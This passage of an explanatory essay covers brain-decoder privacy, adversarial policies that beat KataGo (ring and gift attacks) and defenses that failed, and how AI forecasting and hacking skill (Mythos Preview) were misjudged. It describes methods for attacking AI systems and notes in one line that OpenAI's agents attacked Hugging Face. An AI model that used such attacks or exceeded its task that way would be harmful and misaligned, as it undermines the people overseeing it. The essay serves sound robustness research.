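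In another test, two participants counted shapes of a particular color on a screen. The decoder could output only numbers, and each output did not depend on the previous ones. The numbers still tended to rise as the participants counted, so the rise must have come from the brain signal and not from a language model's knowledge of counting.

Participants also thought freely about things like a favorite movie quote. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish specific sentences because they couldn't tell whether the decoder's sentences reflected what participants had been thinking.

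### Why no decoder reads thoughts in general

All of these systems learned from moments when researchers knew what was in a person's mind because they had supplied the story, video or sentence. Researchers have no transcript of spontaneous thought. They can ask people afterward what they were thinking, but people forget, and putting a thought into words can change it, since some thoughts may never have been in words.

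Recordings from outside the skull contain little that decoders can use, even when people imagine words on request. For *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) recorded many hours of inner speech from a few people and got mostly negative results. Yang and colleagues cite a later attempt to replicate published EEG methods on several datasets, in which the methods beat chance for only 36% of participants on average.

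Imagined speech is hard to decode partly because researchers can't see whether a participant is imagining the right word, or when. For *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) therefore recruited 17 musicians, who are good at keeping time in their heads. The musicians memorized two melodies and two passages from a poem, then heard and imagined them in an MEG scanner while a visual metronome marked the beat.

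A program using the recordings correctly identified which of the four pieces a musician was hearing 72% of the time. When the musician only imagined the piece, it was right 30% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. A model that converted imagined signals into the signals that listening would produce raised the accuracy for imagined pieces to 34%. With the same conversion, a word decoder ranked the right word among 76 candidates higher than chance would, even for people whose recordings it had not been trained on, which is progress but still far from transcribing a sentence.

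*MindAlign* (Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida, 2026) allowed more freedom. Five people silently described pictures in an fMRI scanner over seven days, and a model generated sentences from their brain activity. The version with the best results also received the picture, so it could have produced much of the description from that alone. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, its average score was about 0.75 with the brain signal and 0.72 with noise in its place.

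Liu and colleagues trained a separate brain model for each person, as most researchers do, because brains differ and sensors never sit in quite the same place. Yang and colleagues describe a test of five methods for using EEG to distinguish five imagined words. The methods were right 26 to 30% of the time for people whose data they had trained on, and 19 to 20% for new people, which is no better than guessing.

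Brain2Qwerty v2 made fewer errors when it trained on data from all nine volunteers together. The median volunteer's word error rate was 48% with pooled training and 67% with training on that person's data alone. Each volunteer still spent ten hours in the scanner, but pooling may reduce the time later systems need from each new user.

Decoders could help reveal motives that behavior doesn't, such as whether a poker player who matches a bet wants to win or to flatter an opponent. So far they recover words and scenes, but not yet motives. The player may be thinking "match the bet" in either case.

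### How anyone would notice a wrong sentence

Researchers can check a decoded sentence in an experiment because they supplied the original, but in daily life only the user knows what the sentence should have been, so a safe decoder must let the user reject its output. Yang and colleagues describe a man who used an implanted decoder at home and could correct its text with his gaze. In an earlier version, the decoder learned only from sentences the user had confirmed with an eye tracker, which kept it from training on its own mistakes.

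Checking takes time, though. Some newer systems speak aloud while the user is still trying to form the words, which makes conversation more natural but lets other people hear a mistake before the user can stop it. The home system also occasionally produced nonsense while its user was supposed to be asleep. Nonsense is fairly easy to dismiss, but a language model that always wrote plausible English might instead have produced a request for medicine.

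A patient who can't move even their eyes has no way to confirm a decoder's output independently. If the decoder reports that the patient wants to refuse treatment, asking "is that right?" only produces another answer from the same decoder. Carers could ask questions whose answers they already know, including some with surprising answers, and see how often the decoder gets them right. They could also run it on noise to see what it outputs when there is nothing to read. A good result would justify some trust in simple answers, but much less in a long sentence about a subject the test never covered.

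Using a decoder *on* someone, for example to find out what a witness remembers, would be worse. If the witness denied that the decoded sentence was accurate, an investigator who already suspected a lie might take the denial as further evidence of lying. A fluent sentence could persuade a jury even if most of it came from the language model. The research supports using decoders as communication aids for willing people who can see and reject the output, but not treating decoded text as evidence of what someone thinks.

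### Keeping inner speech private

Implants that decode attempted speech raise a more immediate privacy problem. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined sentences with better-than-chance accuracy. The device might therefore say aloud a rude reply that the user had only imagined.

Researchers tested two safeguards against unintended decoding of inner speech. In the first, they labeled imagined sentences in the training data as silence, so the decoder learned to ignore them. On recorded data, this blocked inner speech without making the decoder worse at attempted speech, but the team hasn't yet tested it in live use. The second safeguard is for devices that decode inner speech on purpose. The device stays locked until the user silently says a keyword, which it correctly detected or ruled out 98.75% of the time in live tests with one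 woman.

Both safeguards protect users from accidents. They offer less protection from whoever controls the software, who could train the decoder differently or remove the keyword. The home system has a privacy mode that stops it from saving data, but as Yang and colleagues point out, this doesn't change what the device outputs.

Decoding with scanners outside the skull requires the person's cooperation, which is the main protection against misuse. Participants in Tang's study could spoil the results by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story, and a decoder trained on one person did poorly on another. Anyone scanning an unwilling person would also have to keep them still. But this protection depends on limits in current methods that researchers are trying to overcome.

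An attacker doesn't always need a decoder that writes sentences to get private information from neural signals. Yang and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people's EEG responses to what they were shown revealed such information. A company that sold headsets and also chose what its users saw might learn private information about them in the same way.

Few laws deal specifically with brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

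Colorado's law protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A company that decodes words may not need to identify anyone. California's law covers signals from nerves throughout the body, while Connecticut's covers only those from the brain and spinal cord. This difference could affect systems like the one in *Myovox* (2026), which reads speech from electrodes on the face without recording from the brain.

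The broadest international statement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and require informed consent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each country writes into law.

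Consent is also a weaker safeguard when people can't know what they are agreeing to. Someone who lets a company store their EEG recordings today is consenting to what current decoders can extract, but a better decoder could extract more from the same recordings years later.

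## KataGo, the superhuman Go program that people learned to beat

A Go program is much easier to check than a brain decoder, because every game has a winner, while only the user knows for certain whether a decoder has printed the right sentence. Even so, people had been playing and studying with KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, for about three years before researchers found a trick that beats it almost every time and that amateurs can learn.

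In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo plays

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are most promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then tries the promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move. Because the network plays better with the search than without it, Wu has the program play huge numbers of games against itself and trains the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network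 makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

KataGo is far better than any human at ordinary Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Before the match he said, "Humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones, and that even after winning he wasn't confident he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone head start.

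### Training a program only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing optimized only to make one system fail. Their adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When most Go programs search for a move, they assume the opponent will play as they would. The adversary instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running a copy of KataGo, which anyone can download, but no knowledge of the numbers inside the network.

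The adversary began by playing at random, so it would have lost every game against the full program. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. Later they also let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

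A second adversary, trained against the patched program, exposed a more serious flaw. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

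The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats those amateurs. Its only opponent in training was KataGo, which kept making the same mistake, so it never had to learn good Go and plays badly against anyone who doesn't make that mistake.

### The ring attack

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. Wang and colleagues call this a *cyclic attack*. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, which a human amateur finds easy. Instead it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

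Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that a stranger was running on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent, human or machine.

The adversary did much worse against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But it had never trained against them, and it used KataGo's network to predict their moves. People have since used the ring attack to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai. The low win rates therefore reflect the adversary's difficulty with unfamiliar opponents more than the safety of those programs. They are also little reassurance for a company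 that keeps its model secret, because an attacker could work out a method on a public system and adapt it by hand.

### Why self-play missed the flaw

Wu told Go Magic that nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge rings, but he offered a partial explanation. A group of stones is safe if it contains two *eyes*, empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonal to it. This shortcut fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, where two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. The network seems to rely on similar shortcuts, and rings are so rare in its games that it has had little chance to learn the exceptions.

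Self-play also tends to preserve a mistake that both sides share. If the network overestimates the safety of rings, neither side is likely to attack one, so few games end in a loss that would correct the error. In theory, ideal self-play would arrive at a strategy that no opponent could exploit, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and the program trains only on those that its own style of play leads to.

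A good record in ordinary games therefore says little about the worst case. The average rate of losing is

Σ P(g) × L(g),

where P(g) is how often a kind of game g comes up and L(g) is how often the program loses it. Suppose that rings come up in one game in 100,000, and that a program loses 97% of those games and no others. Its average rate of losing is about 0.001%. A million ordinary test games would include only about ten rings, and a tester could easily dismiss the losses as flukes. An opponent who can create a ring in every game raises the rate to 97%. The program is exactly the same, but the opponent has changed P(g).

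Further training on ordinary games can improve KataGo's average play without lowering the 97% win rate of the adversarial program trained to beat it. To fix this weakness, developers have to search deliberately for the situations KataGo handles badly.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix this weakness and had good reasons to expect success. Go programs play far better than humans on average, while many other AI systems still struggle to match human performance. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is a contest, programs already train to play well against an opponent, and learning to resist attacks needn't make them worse at the game. The researchers also knew which attack to stop, and it was simple enough to explain to a beginner.

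Wu introduced the first defense in December 2022, when he began having KataGo start a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after more training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Part of the difficulty, as Wu explained under the username lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, was that an early patched network had mostly improved at positions close to the final capture, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

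For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. The new program used a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, and it played at about the level of top professionals when given enough search.

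They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice on rings, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo with practice on rings, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | not given | 78% |

Attackers beat every defense. All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring attack, and they differed only in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Training the attackers that beat the two patched versions of KataGo took 13% and 9% as much computation as training their targets.

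The arms race made KataGo harder to beat. A separate attacker, trained from an earlier starting point, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defended program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

Another attacker found a different flaw in the December 2023 version and won 91% of its games at 512 visits, a superhuman setting. In this *gift attack*, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, KataGo's developer explained that similar shapes appear fairly often in real games, where the rule almost never matters. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule, since its estimates for these positions stay the same when the rule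 changes.

Every defense worked well against attacks that already existed, which makes it easy to overestimate a patch. If a company fixes a flaw and then repeats the attack that exposed it, the attack will probably fail. The company learns much more by paying someone to develop a new attack on the fixed system.

In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defense. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using programs that keep updating while someone is trying to attack them.

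### Where matters stood in 2026

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a later defense, a network that mixed convolutional and transformer designs. They played it against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained rings. The attack succeeded in 24% of the games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. This is a clear improvement, but the adversary had not trained against the new network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary (at 512 visits), but a retrained adversary won 78%.

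KataGo has since moved toward transformers. According to the KataGo (2026) training website, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official version to support them, and the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The new models play better on average and may also have less trouble with rings, but the only way to find out is to train new attackers against them.

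Wu said in the interview, published that March, that KataGo now correctly evaluated the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain, and in how many empty points surround each group, and there are far too many combinations to cover with examples. A person often understands the pattern from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

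### When the flaw matters

Most of KataGo's users will probably never encounter this weakness, because nobody builds these rings in a normal game. Someone who uploads a game to a review service wants to know where they went wrong, and has no reason to trick the program. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* (2026) describes how one such service switched to KataGo's new transformer network and got stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That improvement matters more to its customers than the weakness does. Professionals who train with KataGo are in much the same position.

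The objection fails where someone can influence a system's inputs and benefit from its mistakes. Spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners face such people every day, as do automated trading programs, one of the uses that Wang and colleagues worry about. A weather model doesn't, because storms don't change to exploit its errors. Driverless cars are in between, because most traffic is ordinary but anyone can put something strange on the road. Unusual inputs can also occur by accident, as when a hospital's patients differ from those in a medical system's training data.

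A system can also move from one group to the other without its software changing. The bot that Pelrine beat had been playing ordinary opponents on a public server, and once the attack was public, any of them could use it. A developer who tests a system only on its current users assumes that they won't learn new attacks.

KataGo is still superhuman by the usual test of playing strong opponents who are trying to play good Go. Some people concluded from the attack that it had never been superhuman. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a program had found with a great deal of computation. A program did find the attack, but Pelrine did not need a computer to use it.

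Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call *human robustness*. A system fails it if an observer who knows everything could pick a moment to hand control to an ordinary skilled player, who would then reliably do much better than the system. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because even an amateur could stop the attacks nearly every time.

A person who used KataGo as a tool and approved each move would still have trouble knowing when to step in. They would have no all-knowing observer to tell them, and they could not rely on KataGo's own estimate, which was over 99%, to spot the danger. A supervisor who knew about rings could watch for them, but would not have been ready for the gift attack.

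## How AI's hacking and forecasting skill was misjudged in both directions

KataGo's users knew that it played superhuman Go but not that it misjudged rings of stones, so any limits they set on its use would have been misplaced. With general-purpose models, people overestimate some abilities and underestimate others, often at the same time.

Anyone who deploys such a model has to decide which tasks it does well enough to be trusted with, and which dangerous tasks it does too badly to need safeguards. If they overestimate the model, they will rely on it where it fails, and if they underestimate it, they may release something more dangerous than they realize. The two errors don't cancel out. If a company overestimates its model's legal skill and underestimates its hacking skill, clients will get bad legal advice and criminals will get a useful hacking tool, even if the company is right about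 the model's average ability.

### Forecasting, where the human lead nearly vanished

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will take decades to spread, as those of electricity did. They think AI can outperform people at few real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess. In many other fields, they argue, much of the error is *irreducible*, or unavoidable because of chance, and skilled people are already close to the lowest error possible.

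They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has since run the most direct tests of AI against human forecasters. In February 2026, humans were still ahead, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner was a bot that one man in Texas built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat hundreds of entrants, including four start-ups that had raised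 more than $15 million between them.

The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so a separate Metaculus comparison is more informative. It sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

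A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every season so far. The third column below shows what each average would mean on a single question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 60% | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
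|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | no |

If the two teams had been equally good in the summer, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. But failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the teams were equal. For the spring season, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus calculated that the true average difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals scored better on 64% of those questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

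None of this contradicts the wording of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since matching humans isn't outperforming them. Many of the questions also weren't geopolitical, such as one in the spring about how many cars Tesla would deliver. And Metaculus produces each team's forecast by combining its members' individual forecasts, usually by taking the median, rather than by having ten people debate the evidence.

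Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raised similar objections to another claim of parity. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although teams have consistently done better in controlled trials.

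Good Judgment also suspected some of the systems of copying prediction-market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench. The institute had disclosed the age of its human data and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall. But Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where it said professional forecasters had won every season by a large margin, which is no longer true.

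The results do refute the view, common in 2025, that language models were the wrong kind of program for forecasting. One forecaster who held that view changed his mind in August 2026, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He still thinks AI has worse judgment than people, but he now believes people use judgment largely because they lack time for a full analysis. For example, a bot from Preseen, a start-up he works with, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

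Comparisons of accuracy also leave out cost and speed. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one start-up's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price, expert forecasts are no longer limited to large institutions, even if AI never becomes more accurate than it is today.

The bots may well improve, though. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, they should level off near their present scores. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives 70-30 odds that they will go far beyond the best humans. His rough estimates of their lead are modest in absolute terms. If a market of skilled humans gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. The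 original prediction left open whether that counts as "meaningfully" better. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledged this when they wrote that they weren't sure how much slack to allow for minor human weaknesses.

### Claude Mythos Preview

People misjudged AI's hacking skill in both directions within a few weeks. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before the flaws became widely known. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members.

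Skeptics soon pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who had expressed worry about Mythos in a video a few days after its announcement, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolved much of the argument by separating two skills that an attacker needs, *vulnerability discovery* and *exploit development*. For example, a program might copy a user's name into a space in memory that is too small for a long one. Vulnerability discovery is noticing this flaw, and exploit development is working out exactly which name to type so that the overflow makes the computer run the attacker's commands.

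Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The skeptics had underestimated the gap between the two models for two reasons. Some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the tests were *saturated*, meaning both models scored near the maximum. Later tests were less saturated and showed a large gap.

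The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear, though it looks even more dramatic. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to spending on the search, a model no better than its predecessors would have produced the same increase on 3.6 times the budget. Nobody has published the figures needed to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending.

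Curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was a fairer test of Mythos Preview because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new kinds of flaw.

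Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was probably better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This still saves a lot of work, since a person has to check each report. It also depends on the ability to build exploits, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

Even the clearer result may not accurately predict how a model would perform in real attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

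### Help that was smaller than it felt

The clearest evidence of overestimation comes from trials that measured how much AI helped people with real work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were hands-on steps like those used in building a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set, and the difference was not statistically significant.

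Many people had expected models of that period to help more, because they did well on written questions about biology. But the trial doesn't show that the help was worthless. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and so few people finished all five that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, so it is a weak reason to relax access limits on biology tools.

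In a 2025 trial, METR compared how much programmers thought AI sped up their work with how much it actually did. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

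These experts were judging their own work in their own field, so they were about as well placed as anyone to notice the effect. If they could be wrong about even its direction, a manager who asks staff whether an AI tool is helping will learn how they feel about it, but not necessarily whether it saves time.

### Why impressions and test scores mislead

Humans usually learn easy things before hard ones, so someone who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. Models don't always follow this order, but people tend to judge them as they would judge a person. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing the answer to one question, revised their predictions of whether another would be answered correctly. They found that when mistakes have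 serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it on too many other tasks.

Suppose a correct answer from a model saves a company $1 and a wrong one costs it $9. Using the model pays off only if it is right more than 90% of the time. The staff see a strong model do some difficult work and guess that it is 95% reliable on a routine task, but it is actually 80% reliable. Using it loses the company an average of $1 per task (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $9 = −$1). A weaker model that had made a few visible mistakes would have cost the company nothing, because nobody would have used it.

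People can easily make this kind of mistake about the forecasting bots. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A person who can predict an election can usually also say something sensible about its effect on the market. A minister who consults the winner of the Metaculus Cup will probably want to ask what would happen if the government adopted a policy, and the Cup doesn't test that.

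Demonstrations mislead for the same reason. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. A human who did this alone would be a formidable engineer. But in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public examples. Google had not checked whether the agents copied any of them. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

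Tests can also understate what a model can do, because its performance depends on the instructions and software around it. In forecasting, Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems that start-ups build with forecasting scaffolds. In the spring season, Metaculus ran 65 simple bots on well-known models, all with essentially the same prompt and most with a news search. For the first time, none of them reached the top ten. The bots that did used more elaborate methods, such as running several searches in parallel and combining repeated forecasts. A company that tests its model with a single plain prompt may therefore underestimate what outsiders with more time can get it to do after release.

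Other tests overstate ability by leaving out the obstacles of real work. ExploitGym, the problem set OpenAI's agents were working on before they attacked Hugging Face, gives the model a description of each vulnerability and switches off the standard protections of real computers. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models excel at, and hardly tests the judgment needed to prepare a legal filing. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

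Their rule fits the biology trial well. Written questions about a laboratory procedure are easy to mark, but they don't test whether a beginner can keep cells alive. The rule works less well for Mythos Preview, where the more realistic tests showed a larger lead over GPT-5.5 than the easy ones did, so a developer can't just discount every test score as too high.

### Whether staged release corrects the errors

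Such errors may shrink if developers release a model to a few users first and keep measuring it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that developers can be sure how useful an application is in practice only by building it and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. In May 2026, they added that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare for new abilities.

Mythos Preview is a good test of this reply, which holds up for the model's skill at exploiting flaws. In April, people were comparing the wrong version of the model on tests that were too easy. By June 11, Epoch AI could publish an estimate based on better tests of the right version. In the meantime, attackers had no general access to the model, and its first users were repairing their software. If Anthropic had trusted the early comparisons and released it as just another model like GPT-5.5, the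 better estimate would have come after the damage was done.

The staged release made it harder to measure the model's skill at finding flaws, because Anthropic gave the organizations the model and the money to use it at the same time. Two months of use by some of the world's largest technology companies led to many repaired flaws but didn't show how much better the model was than older ones. It would be more useful to run an older model and a new one on the same code with the same budget, then count the flaws that people could confirm. This would cost little compared with $100 million in credits.

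The first users also differ from the people a developer worries about. The members of Project Glasswing were examining their own software, which they fully understood, so their reports are little help in predicting how a criminal would fare against a bank that was watching for intruders. To learn that, developers need to pay people to attempt such attacks, much as the Go researchers trained new opponents against each patched version of KataGo.

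Staged release helps only if someone recognizes a jump in ability before general release. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, but IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes another notable jump two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had put on general sale. Restricting a model also gains only limited time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals, especially governments, to match the most advanced models within months, and Anthropic released the slightly stronger Mythos 5 two days before Epoch AI published its estimate for the predecessor.

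AI's forecasting skill is easier to track, since every question eventually has an answer and Metaculus can run a new season every few months. But the seasons measure only skill on questions that can be settled quickly. Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated the progress of AI itself every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. A developer who relies on such forecasts to decide when to test for a dangerous ability may well start too late.

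METR's trial of programmers was also difficult to repeat because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for part of a study. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. In a February 2026 update, METR reported that programmers who had returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit because of the missing programmers and tasks, and it began to redesign the experiment.

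## Medical AI and the doctor who is meant to check it

Karnofsky's 2012 case for tools depended on a person who reads the output and decides what to do with it. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how well this works, because hospitals already use AI this way and researchers can follow patients to find out whether the doctor or the AI was right. Doctors should also be better at checking AI than most users, because they have years of training, can examine the patient, and are responsible for the decision.

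### An alarm that is usually false

*Sepsis* is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in deaths for each hour treatment is delayed, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score gets too high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

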